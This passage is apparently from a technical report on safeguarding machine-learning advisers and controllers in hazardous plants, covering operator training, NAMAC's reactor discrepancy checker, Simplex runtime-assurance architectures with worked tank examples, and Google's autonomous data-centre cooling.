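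At the rates in the worked example, the model makes a wrong diagnosis once every twelve or thirteen years, so some operators would hardly ever see one at work. Training has to make up for this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does not teach operators what a plausible wrong diagnosis looks like. Instructors can mix such errors with correct advice in simulator sessions, so that operators cannot guess which is which.

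These sessions would also provide the missing numbers, if the plant collects enough results. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 58–92%. If a whole crew catches 80 of 100, the interval for the crew's rate is narrower, at about 71–87%.

Instructors should also record when people reject right advice, because people who meet many planted errors may start to distrust the model in general. Suppose that training cut the accepted wrong diagnoses in the example from 6 to 3 but raised the rejected right ones from 4 to 10. Total errors would rise from 10 to 13, and the training would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

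## NAMAC: checking a reactor adviser against what the plant then does

Even well-trained operators will sometimes accept wrong advice. Software that recommends an action can also predict its effect, which gives another chance to catch the error after they have acted. If the plant doesn't respond as predicted, something was wrong with the advice or with how the plant carried it out. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) compares the predicted and actual responses and calls for a shutdown if they differ too much. A team led by North Carolina State University developed it with Idaho National Laboratory and the engineering firm Zachry.

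The team tested NAMAC on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a former American test reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Two pumps push the sodium through the core. If one fails, the flow drops and the fuel heats up, but operators can compensate by speeding up the other. The reactor's emergency procedure requires them to restore normal flow or, if they cannot, shut the reactor down.

### From three temperatures to a recommendation

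The first version of NAMAC, described in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020), is a chain of separate components, which the team calls digital twins, followed by a check.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Sodium temperature at three places | Peak temperature at the centre of the fuel |
| Strategy list | Fuel temperature and the limits of the working pump | Possible pump speeds and starting points |
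| Prediction | Fuel temperature, its rate of change and one option from the list | Highest fuel temperature during the event |
| Choice | The predictions for all options | The option with the largest safety margin |
| Check | The prediction and plant data after the action | Continue or shut down |

The safety margin is 685°C, a limit the researchers set themselves, minus the highest predicted fuel temperature. If no option has a positive margin, NAMAC recommends a shutdown.

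Diagnosis has a narrower meaning in NAMAC than in the Korean models. The researchers assumed that no sensor can measure the fuel temperature directly, so a neural network infers it from measurements of the sodium. The network does not identify the fault, because the tests included only pump failures. The tests therefore cannot show what NAMAC would do if it mistook one kind of fault for another. In the 2021 version, the researchers also supplied the failed pump's final condition, which the diagnosis model was meant to determine.

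### One pump at half speed

For training, the team simulated 1,024 runs of 200 seconds each. In every run, the first pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. The runs differed only in the second pump's final speed and the fuel temperature at which that pump started to speed up.

The main test used the same failure. Ten seconds after the failure began, NAMAC recommended immediately raising the second pump to its maximum, 150% of normal speed. This kept the fuel below 655.5°C. NAMAC had predicted a higher peak, 664.1°C, so its error was on the safe side. Without any action, the fuel would have reached 698.8°C about 43 seconds after the recommendation.

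The test conditions were favourable. The same program, GOTHIC, generated the training data and simulated the plant, and its sensor readings contained no measurement error. The simulation also paused while NAMAC calculated, and nobody had to read the advice or decide whether to follow it. In a real control room, the calculation, reading and decision would have taken up some of the 43 seconds.

The accuracy standard was also loose. Lin and colleagues accepted typical errors of up to 5%, or about 30°C, but the predicted margin to the limit was only 20.9°C. A model could meet this standard and still predict a safe temperature when the fuel would exceed the limit.

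### Failures outside the training range

The team also tested NAMAC on failures in which the pumps slowed down faster or more gently than in training, with the final check switched off. NAMAC handled most of the gentler failures correctly. In the faster ones, it classed a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe, which is the most dangerous kind of error for an adviser.

In *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the models as recurrent neural networks, which use the order of past readings as well as the latest values. They generated about 12,000 runs for training and testing. For the diagnosis model, they trained both kinds of network on 50% pump malfunctions and tested them on others. The typical errors below are square roots of the published mean squared errors.

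| Pump malfunction | Original network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in training | 1.6°C | 1.4°C |
| 25% | 4.4°C | 2.2°C |
| 75% | 4.8°C | 1.2°C |
| 50%, with 0.1% noise in the core outlet temperature | 1.8°C | 13.9°C |

The recurrent network performed better on unfamiliar malfunctions but was far more sensitive to noise in one sensor. Noise of 0.1% is less than half a degree at the core outlet, where the sodium is at about 443°C. The recurrent network responds strongly to changes between readings, so it probably responded to the noise as if the temperature had changed. The researchers still chose it because it performed better outside the training range.

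The choice of sensors may matter as much as the type of network. In *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*, a dissertation from the same project, Joomyung Lee inferred the fuel temperature to within 1% despite 5% random noise. The most useful input was the flow through the first pump, which the 2021 diagnosis model did not use. Lee's model also worked for pump conditions up to 20% outside the training range, but performed poorly beyond that.

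The 2021 team then ran the whole chain on 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. Prediction errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque (turning force) or lost it faster than 5% per second. In three cases, all complete losses at 10% per second, the error was large enough to fail the final check.

### Following a wrong diagnosis through the chain

In the 2020 test, the diagnosis was wrong by up to 13°C shortly before the recommendation, but the recommendation was still sound. The first version always chose the option with the largest margin, and an error that shifts every prediction by the same amount does not change which margin is largest. Such an error can still make an unsafe option look acceptable, or a safe one unacceptable. Lin and colleagues found that diagnosis errors strongly affect which actions are selected.

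Errors can also grow in the prediction step. Besides the fuel temperature, the 2020 model used its rate of change:

rate = (temperature now − temperature Δt earlier) / Δt

An error in the diagnosis cancels out of this formula only if it is constant. Suppose the diagnosis is 5°C too low at first and 10°C too low ten seconds later. The rate is then 0.5°C per second too low, and a prediction that extends this rate for 40 seconds will be 10 + 20 = 30°C too low.

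The next example, also invented, adds a choice of actions. The fuel is at 630°C and rising by 2°C per second, but the diagnosed values are 620°C and 1.5°C per second. The temperature will peak in 40 seconds. Raising the second pump's torque by 20% cuts the rise by a quarter, and raising it by 40% cuts the rise by half.

| Extra torque | Predicted peak | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 665°C | 690°C |
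| 40% | 650°C | 670°C |

The 2020 version would choose the 40% increase because its predicted margin is larger. The fuel would stay below 685°C, so the error does no harm at this step.

The 2021 version would probably choose differently. It scores fuel temperature, core power and pump torque separately, giving each 5 points a second in its best range, 1 point in an acceptable range and −10 outside both. Fuel anywhere between 615 and 685°C earns 1 point, so the two options score about the same for fuel. A torque change of up to 25% earns 5 points, and a larger one of up to 50% earns 1. If core power makes no difference, NAMAC recommends the 20% increase. The initial error of 10°C has grown to 25°C and led to an action that takes the fuel 5°C over the limit.

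The boundaries between ranges can also magnify small errors. In the 46 tests, the average error in the score for core power fell from 1.07 to 0.004 when the researchers widened the two power ranges from 10% and 20% to 15% and 30%. The error fell because fewer predictions were on the wrong side of a boundary, not because the predictions had improved.

Because the scores are added together, extra time at the best power level can also outweigh time above the fuel limit. Ten seconds above the limit scores 150 points less than ten seconds in the best range, but keeping power in its best range for 40 seconds longer adds 160. With equal weights, NAMAC could therefore recommend an action that it predicts will exceed the fuel limit, unless the software removes such actions before scoring. Lin and colleagues describe the points as synthetic and the ranges as arbitrary, and they were demonstrating the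 method rather than proposing final values.

### What the check compares

In the 2021 demonstration, NAMAC gave its advice 20 seconds into the run and checked the result at 100 and 200 seconds. It compared two predictions, for fuel temperature and core power, with what happened:

discrepancy = root mean square difference / value at the start

The root mean square difference measures the typical gap between prediction and observation over the period. If either discrepancy exceeded 10%, the program would send a shutdown command to the simulated reactor. In this run, the discrepancies were 0.60% and 0.88% for power and 0.48% and 0.43% for fuel temperature, so the reactor kept running.

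This kind of check is useful for continuous validation because it works without anyone knowing what the fault really was. Each recommendation comes with a prediction that can soon be compared with what the plant does. Engineers could also check predictions during normal operation, although good results there would be little evidence of how accurate the predictions are in accidents.

The 10% limit was only for demonstration, and it is much too loose for fuel temperature. Normal fuel temperature is about 606°C, so 10% is 61°C, nearly three times the predicted margin in the 2020 test. In one database of 5,000 runs, fuel temperature stayed between 92% and 107% of normal, so a model that always predicted the normal temperature would have passed the fuel check on every run. Core power ranged from 60% to 110% in the same runs, which made the power check harder to pass.

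Averaging over time can hide a late error. Suppose the prediction is perfect for 70 seconds and then 150°C too low for the last 10 seconds. The root mean square difference is 150 × √(10/80), or about 53°C, which is still under the limit.

A failed check leads to a shutdown, as does the conventional emergency procedure if operators cannot restore normal conditions. For smaller discrepancies, a plant could instead withdraw the advice and have operators return to the conventional procedure. Either response has to work when the cause is unknown, because a discrepancy does not show whether the model was wrong, the pump failed to respond or a second fault occurred. Operators may also have changed the recommended action, so the software should recalculate its prediction for the action they took.

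### A limit that is too tight and one that is too loose

The numbers in this example are invented. The difference between predicted and observed temperature averages zero when the advice is right and 30°C when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 5°C in both cases. The software checks once after each recommendation.

| Limit | Right advice that fails the check | Wrong advice that passes |
|---|---|---|
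| 6°C | 23% | Almost none |
| 18°C | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 40°C | Almost none | 98% |

With the 6°C limit, a plant with four abnormal events a year would have almost one needless shutdown a year. If the software checked twice and the errors were independent, about 41% of correct advice would fail at least one check. Operators would soon want to switch the check off. The 40°C limit would cause no needless shutdowns but would miss nearly every error.

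The 18°C limit works well here because right and wrong advice produce clearly different results, but real errors vary in size, and some will be too small to distinguish from noise. The limit should also be smaller than the predicted safety margin, or the fuel could exceed its safe temperature and still pass the check.

### Errors that appear late or not at all

The check can detect a bad action only after it has begun to affect the plant. In the 2021 demonstration, the second pump was to start speeding up at 68 seconds. If the change took 50 seconds, as in the training data, it was still under way at the first check, 80 seconds after the recommendation. By comparison, the fuel temperature in the 2020 test would have peaked after about 43 seconds if nobody had acted.

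Checking sooner helps only if the error is already large enough to detect. In the invented example with 20% extra torque, the gap between the predicted and actual fuel temperatures starts at 10°C and grows by 0.375°C per second. It reaches 18°C after about 21 seconds, and the fuel passes 685°C after about 37. That leaves roughly 16 seconds to shut the reactor down, assuming the software knows the actual fuel temperature.

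NAMAC doesn't have the true fuel temperature. The "observed" temperature in the check comes from the same diagnosis model that made the original error. If the error keeps growing as in the example, the model will diagnose 665°C when the fuel is at 690°C. The prediction is also 665°C, so the fuel check finds no discrepancy.

Core power is a better test because sensors measure it. In this reactor, rising temperature automatically reduces power, so an unexpected fall in power could reveal overheating that the diagnosis model has missed. Power should therefore have the tighter limit in this check.

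The training data are another shared source of error. The diagnosis and prediction models were both trained on GOTHIC simulations. If real fuel were 30°C hotter than simulated fuel at the same sodium temperatures, both models could underestimate the fuel temperature by 30°C and still agree. The team's tests could not reveal such an error, because they also used GOTHIC to simulate the plant.

### Later checks and a measure of trust

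Later work added a check on whether the diagnosis model is being used outside its training data. *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) estimates the uncertainty caused by a network's lack of relevant examples. One of its methods trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their outputs, which tend to be similar where the networks have training data and to differ elsewhere.

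For example, five networks might predict 639, 640, 640, 640 and 641°C for a familiar pump failure, with a standard deviation of 0.6°C. For an unfamiliar one, they might predict 600, 625, 640, 660 and 675°C. The average is 640°C in both cases, but the standard deviation in the second is 26°C, so the software should not rely on that average. Unlike the comparison with the plant, this check can be made before anyone acts on the advice. However, networks trained on the same flawed simulation can all give similar wrong answers.

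Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, combined the two checks. Their version calls for a shutdown if the diagnosis model is outside its training range at the time of the check, even if the prediction seems to match. It also replaces the average difference with the difference at that moment. Averaging therefore no longer obscures a late error, but a brief error between checks can go unnoticed.

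They also estimated how far to trust NAMAC's advice. Even when every check during operation has passed, their calculated confidence that the advice is correct is 79%. The figure comes almost entirely from four numbers:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79

Each 0.9 is the researchers' own judgement of whether one of the two discrepancy limits is right. The other two numbers come from tests of the training-range check. The limits are therefore the least certain part of the check. Wang and colleagues note that the method may give only a lower bound, so 79% does not mean that one recommendation in five would be wrong.

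A separate estimate, based on how the team developed the system, gave 70%. This assumes that NAMAC's overall structure is adequate. Using the researchers' weights, the models alone would score about 58%. The score is low partly because nobody had compared the simulated peak fuel temperature with experimental data.

Sensor failures are another gap. In a 2020 test, the software replaced a failed sensor's missing readings with an average of its valid ones, and the inferred fuel temperature began to swing widely 10 to 20 seconds later. The 2024 estimate assumes that NAMAC can reliably detect failed sensors, but the team had not yet built that function.

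Another paper from 2024, *Using generative AI to implement the discrepancy checker*, tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the check and as a chatbot for operators. It describes the work as preliminary and calls for extensive testing. A language model might help operators find information, but checking whether two numbers differ by more than a set limit takes only a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly.

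## The Simplex architecture: a verified controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture intervenes earlier than NAMAC's check, which works only after an action has begun to affect the plant. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, runs the plant while a monitor checks its commands and the plant's state. If the next command could put the plant in a state from which a simple, verified backup controller could no longer return it to safety, the monitor switches control to the backup.

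The Simplex architecture dates from 1994, when engineers wanted a safe way to try new control software on dangerous equipment. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted component while it runs and overriding it before it breaks a safety limit.

The untrusted component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that takes over from the pilot shortly before a crash into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, which makes the design relevant to operators who may be acting on bad advice.

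### A tank that must not overfill

In this invented example, a controller fills a tank through an inlet valve. The level must stay below 10 m and can rise by at most 0.2 m a minute. The backup can only close the valve, which takes 5 minutes. Once a minute, the monitor selects whether the controller or the backup controls the valve.

The safe set contains every state in which the plant is within its limit, here any level below 10 m. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limit from then on. If the valve starts to close now, the level can still rise by 0.2 × 5 = 1 m, counting full inflow until the valve has shut. With the valve open, the plant is therefore recoverable only below 9 m. At 9.5 m the tank is still within its limit, but closing the valve may no longer keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues compare this kind of state to a car two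 feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. (They reserve the term "safe set" for states that can stay safe, and call the larger set the constraint set.)

The switching rule also has to allow for the minute until the monitor's next decision:

switching level = 10 − 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 8.8 m

| Level with the valve open | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.8 m | Leave the controller in charge for another minute |
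| 8.8 m to just under 9 m | Keep the tank within its limit, but only by closing the valve now |
| 9 m to just under 10 m | Close the valve, perhaps too late |

Now suppose that a person who needs 15 minutes to respond replaces the automatic switch. Action must begin at

10 − 0.2 × (15 + 5) = 6.0 m

The slower response reduces the usable height of the same tank by 2.8 m. It also weakens the guarantee, because a person's response time is an estimate, whereas a computer's decision period is fixed. An operator who took 20 minutes instead of 15 could let the level reach 11 m.

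### How a barrier certificate proves that the backup works

Simple arithmetic shows that the backup works for the tank, but for a plant with many interacting variables, engineers need a proof that covers every recoverable state without simulating each one. They can use a barrier certificate, a function usually written h that turns the plant's state into a single number. The number must be zero or negative in every unsafe state, and if it starts above zero, the backup must keep it there.

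For the tank, let r be the number of minutes that the valve still needs to close, which is 5 when it is fully open. A suitable function is

h = 10 − level − 0.2 × r

If the level is 10 m or more, h cannot be positive. While the backup is closing the valve, r falls by 1 each minute, which raises h by 0.2. The level rises by at most 0.2 m in the same minute, which lowers h by at most 0.2. So h never falls, and once the valve has shut, the level stops rising. If h is positive when the backup takes over, it stays positive, and the level stays below 10 m.

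The general condition is slightly looser:

rate of change of h + σ(h) ≥ 0

Here σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The backup may therefore let h fall while the plant is far from danger, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

Finding such a function is the difficult part. Damare, Roy and colleagues use two methods in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. One is an optimisation technique for plants whose equations are polynomials. The other trains a neural network to act as h, then uses a mathematical solver to look for states that break the conditions. The network is retrained on each counterexample, and it counts as a certificate only once the solver has verified that it meets the conditions. A learned component can therefore be part of a safety proof, provided that a check other than its test score confirms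 it.

### From the certificate to a switching rule

The certificate proves that the backup can rescue the plant from any state in which h is positive, so the monitor must switch before the untrusted controller can bring h to zero. In the tank, that controller can lower h by at most 0.2 in a minute, so the monitor switches when h is 0.2 or less. With the valve open, the switching level is again 8.8 m.

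In most plants, h does not change at a steady rate. Damare and colleagues predict its value one time step ahead from its current value and its derivatives:

predicted h = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

The step length is η, and h′ and h″ are the first and second time derivatives of h under the proposed command. The monitor subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches if the result is zero or less. That error bound holds only within the plant's normal operating range, so the monitor also switches if the plant could leave this range during the next step. Some earlier designs calculate every state the plant could reach, which takes much more computation than evaluating one formula.

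### The microgrid experiments

Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar unit's voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a long-established type of voltage controller. The monitor made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds.

To test whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the limit. It switched after an average of 127.4 steps, and without the switch the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 steps, about three steps (9 milliseconds) later. With the neural-network certificate, the margin was about two steps.

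Over 100 runs in ordinary operation, the network brought the voltage close to its target in 84.3 milliseconds on average, against 115.7 for the backup, and held it closer afterwards. The monitor never switched to the backup during those runs. The researchers then used an attack that searches for states in which the network behaves badly, and found five from 100,000 starting states. All five led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did when the monitor and backup were in place.

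A hundred clean runs had not revealed the five failures, and random testing on any practical scale might well have missed them too. The monitor handled them without anyone having to find them first, which is the main argument for this design over more testing. However, the results come from simulating one small network with a single safety limit. The method does not yet account for noise or other uncertainty in the plant, and the battery had to stay in one mode, charging or discharging, throughout each run.

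### Giving control back and retraining the network

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control once it has taken over. This is simple, but after one brief mistake the plant runs without its better controller until someone restores it. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the plant is out of danger, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. In the tank, returning control at 8.79 m could trigger another switch within a minute, while waiting until the level falls to 8.0 m would leave at least four minutes before the next switch, even at full inflow.

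In Damare and colleagues' design, the monitor hands back control when h is large enough that, at its current rate of change, it would take at least m steps to reach zero. They chose this rule by judgement and did not have to prove it. If the monitor hands back control too early, the switching rule still applies and the backup takes over again, so the mistake reduces performance but does not compromise safety. Hobbs and colleagues mention other systems in which an operator has to assess the problem before returning control.

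The microgrid uses a version called Neural Simplex, which also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The command that caused the switch goes into the training data with a large penalty, and the backup's commands serve as further examples. The researchers repeated this for each of the five weak points, then tested the retrained network on all five.

| Steps of margin required (m) | Average time on the backup | Retrained network alone |
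|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 steps (26 ms) | Still failed from some of the five states |
| 3 | 13 steps (42 ms) | Safe from all five |
| 4 | 18 steps (58 ms) | Safe from all five |

Running longer on the backup controller probably helped because it supplied more training examples. But the test reused the states that the network had just trained on, so it doesn't show whether retraining created new weak points in other states.

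For most software in a hazardous plant, retraining during operation would invalidate the approval, because the approved program would no longer be the one in use. In a Simplex architecture, the safety proof does not rely on any assumption about the network, so it remains valid after retraining. The plant model, the sensors and the backup controller need continuous validation, but they are simpler than the network and change less often.

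### A backup that nobody has verified

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) warn that a Simplex design loses all its guarantees if engineers assume the backup is correct without proving it. Many published designs make this assumption because proving that a backup will stay safe indefinitely is hard.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The backup extends it into a complete plan that ends in a state the plant can hold indefinitely. The monitor simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the test, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor follows the plan it stored earlier.

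Suppose the tank is at 8.7 m, and the plan is to fill for one more minute, then close the valve and keep it closed. The level would reach at most 8.7 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 9.9 m, so the monitor accepts the plan. A minute later the level is 8.9 m, and a similar plan could reach 10.1 m. The monitor rejects it and uses the stored plan, whose next command is to close the valve, so the level stops at 9.9 m or lower.

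The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that has passed the test, so it always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if neither controller is reliable. However, a monitor that rejected every proposal would be just as safe, and the main controller would never be in control. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives the conditions under which the main controller keeps control throughout. The main controller must propose only commands after which a safe plan still exists, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan.

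In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing the same circle, imperfect neural networks caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly. With the monitor, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

This is consistent with Maderbacher and colleagues, since somebody still has to verify the backup's behaviour, and Mehmood and colleagues do it one plan at a time. Their approach needs more computing during operation and depends completely on the simulation's model.

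### A pendulum and a rover

Most Simplex studies use only simulation, but Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two working machines. In each, software divides a single chip into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network, and the other holds the monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors, so a crash or cyberattack in the network's part should not reach the other. Three of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that makes this software.

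The first machine balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Its monitor calculates an instability index from the two angles and their speeds:

index = xᵀPx

Here, x is the list of four values, and P is a table of weights that the researchers chose so that the backup can recover the pendulum whenever the index is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and switches back when the index falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough to disrupt the network's control, the backup stabilized the pendulum.

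The proof requires the monitor to test the state that the next command could produce, but Nesti and colleagues' monitor tests only the pendulum's current state. In the tank, the same shortcut would mean switching at 9.0 m instead of 8.8 m. At 8.99 m the monitor would wait another minute, and the level could then reach 10.19 m. The researchers explain that computing time was short, that their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious and that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it means that safety is supported by experiments and has not been proved.

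The pendulum's controller works in periods of 4 milliseconds, and the longest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds. Because this leaves little margin, the monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived, which would catch frozen output.

The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. As the rover nears an obstacle, its backup limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1 metre a second, and then stops it. A person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The speed limits slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

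The researchers set the rover's zones by experiment, and nobody has proved them safe. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Engineers would probably have to work in much the same way for a plant whose equations are incomplete.

### What makes the proof invalid

All these guarantees depend on conditions that the monitor cannot confirm by itself.

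**The plant model may be wrong.** If the tank can fill at 0.25 m a minute instead of 0.2, a level of 8.79 m can rise by 1.5 m before the valve shuts, reaching 10.29 m. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for a range of disturbances, but a wider range means switching earlier. A model can also become wrong over time. If wear slows the valve from 5 minutes to 8, the level could reach 10.59 m, even though the monitor's software is unchanged.

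If the gauge reads 0.5 m too low, the level could reach almost 10.5 m, and if the gauge freezes, the monitor might never switch to the verified controller. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate module to detect sensor faults but did not build one. Checks like those Argonne developed would suit this module. The F-16 system does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a bad navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

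In the tank, both controllers use the same valve, so switching between them does not help if the valve jams open. The microgrid's network and backup use the same measurements, and the rover's network and monitor rely on the same laser scanner. Simplex backups like these protect against bad software but would not pass the independence tests for a protection layer, so the plant still needs a trip with its own sensor and valve.

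The proof applies only if the plant starts in a recoverable state. If the tank is already at 9.5 m when the monitor starts, or a sudden surge takes it there, the proof does not guarantee safety. Some plants also have no single command that will keep them safe if held. Closing the inlet is safe only if the liquid has somewhere else to go, and a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling to remove its decay heat. Designers let an aircraft circle because it cannot stop in mid-air, but a chemical reaction that cooling can no longer control has no equivalent fallback.

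### The cost of needless switching

A switching rule based on the worst case will often act when nothing would have gone wrong. Suppose the tank usually fills at 0.05 m a minute. If that rate continued, the monitor could wait until 9.7 m. It switches at 8.8 m, 18 minutes earlier, because the inflow might jump to its maximum at any moment. In the microgrid, an early switch means a few milliseconds of slightly worse control. In a plant where the backup is a full shutdown, it could stop production for days and put extra demands on the protection systems.

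Needless switching can also affect whether people keep the system on. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

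A plant's verified controller cannot always wait until any alert operator would have acted, because that could be too late. A pilot can see the danger clearly and recover in seconds, but a process operator may need a quarter of an hour to find the cause of a rising level.

A more exact recoverable set reduces needless switches without reducing safety. The tank calculation assumed full inflow until the valve had shut. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level rises by only 0.5 m, and the switch can wait until 9.3 m. Maderbacher and colleagues automate this kind of improvement. When the main controller's action would take the plant outside the known recoverable set, their system gives control to the backup. It then tries to prove that the backup could have recovered from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state to the set and leaves the main controller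 in control the next time.

Another option is to correct a command instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that pick the safe command closest to the one proposed. In the tank, such a filter might throttle the inlet as the level approached its limit, and operators would see the tank fill more slowly instead of stopping abruptly. However, the calculation is more complex, so engineers have more software to verify.

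### Monitoring advice instead of commands

A diagnosis model sends no commands, so a monitor has nothing to intercept until an operator acts. As on the F-16, the monitor can check the operator's command before it reaches the machine, whatever advice led to it. It can also check a recommendation before the operator sees it. With the tank at 7 m, the monitor would accept a recommendation to fill for 8 minutes, which takes the level to 8.6 m at most, but reject one to fill for 12 minutes, which could take it to 9.4 m, outside the recoverable set.

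Checking recommendations does not catch a wrong recommendation to do nothing, because there is no action to simulate. If a model classifies operation as normal while the level climbs, only a monitor that tests the plant's state will react.

Neither check establishes whether a diagnosis is true. Suppose the tank is leaking, but the model misdiagnoses the falling level as a customer drawing more product and recommends a higher inflow. At 6 m the recommendation passes easily, and the level stays below 10 m as the proof guarantees, but the extra product leaks onto the ground. The monitor allows this because it covers only the harms that engineers wrote into the safe set.

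The monitor can also overrule a correct diagnosis. If the gauge reads 1 m too high and the model correctly diagnoses the error, the monitor will still close the valve at a reading of 8.8 m, when the real level is 7.8 m, stopping production unnecessarily. Repairing the gauge is safer than letting the model's diagnosis cancel the switch, which would recreate the weakness at Three Mile Island.

Building on the stored plan of Mehmood and colleagues, advisory software could show operators the latest time at which they can still abandon a recommendation. With the inlet fully open at 7 m, they would have 10 minutes before the valve had to start closing. None of these studies tested such a display, and it would be only as accurate as the plant model used to calculate that time.

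Operators and an automatic switch can also work in sequence. If the tank filled at its maximum rate, an alarm at 6.0 m would give operators only 14 minutes before the switch acted at 8.8 m, so the alarm has to sound at 5.8 m to give them their full 15 minutes. They can use that time to look for the cause with the model's help, and if the model misleads them, the valve still starts to close at 8.8 m.

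## Google's cooling plants: from recommendations to direct control

Most of the Simplex experiments ran in simulations or on laboratory machines. In 2018 Google reported a similar arrangement in working plants, the cooling systems of its data centres. Software developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind had previously recommended settings to the operators, but now applied them itself, with a conventional controller ready to take over.

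A data centre holds thousands of servers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Water carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors, and large refrigeration machines called chillers help when the weather is too warm for the towers alone. An operator or a control program decides how many machines to run and chooses a setpoint, or target value, for each temperature, flow and pressure.

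### Why the operators wanted the change

The project began with a neural network that predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014), the network used 19 variables and was 99.6% accurate. High accuracy is easier to reach because PUE varies little. If it stayed between 1.08 and 1.12, a program that always predicted 1.10 would be at least 98% accurate. Joe Kava, Google's head of data centres, said at the time that he still wanted engineers to review the recommendations.

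Evans and Gao (2016) describe a larger version in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. One group of networks predicted PUE, and two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

The operators learned from the system, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found the advice took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. The new system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, far too many for anyone to review carefully.

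Google removed the human check because it was laborious. Gamble and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators had rejected, or how many of those rejections were right, which would be the best evidence of whether the check was still catching errors.

### The five-minute cycle

Each decision has five steps:

1. The software in the cloud receives a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
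2. Neural networks predict the energy efficiency and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software discards actions that break its safety constraints or in which it has low confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The control system at the data centre checks that action against its own constraints.
5. If the action passes, the local system carries it out.

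Gamble and Gao don't explain how the software calculates confidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for a later DeepMind system, whose algorithm they call similar. As in the later NAMAC work, several networks, here ten, predict each measurement that has a limit. For an upper limit, an action survives only if

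average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F and the networks' average prediction is 44.2°F. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5°F, adding it to the average gives 44.7°F and the software allows the action. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 1.0°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the software rejects the same action.

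Even if the networks' disagreement matched their true error, an action that only just passed this test would break the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues could accept this thin margin because their customers tolerated small violations, but a limit that protects lives would need a much wider one.

### Eight safety mechanisms
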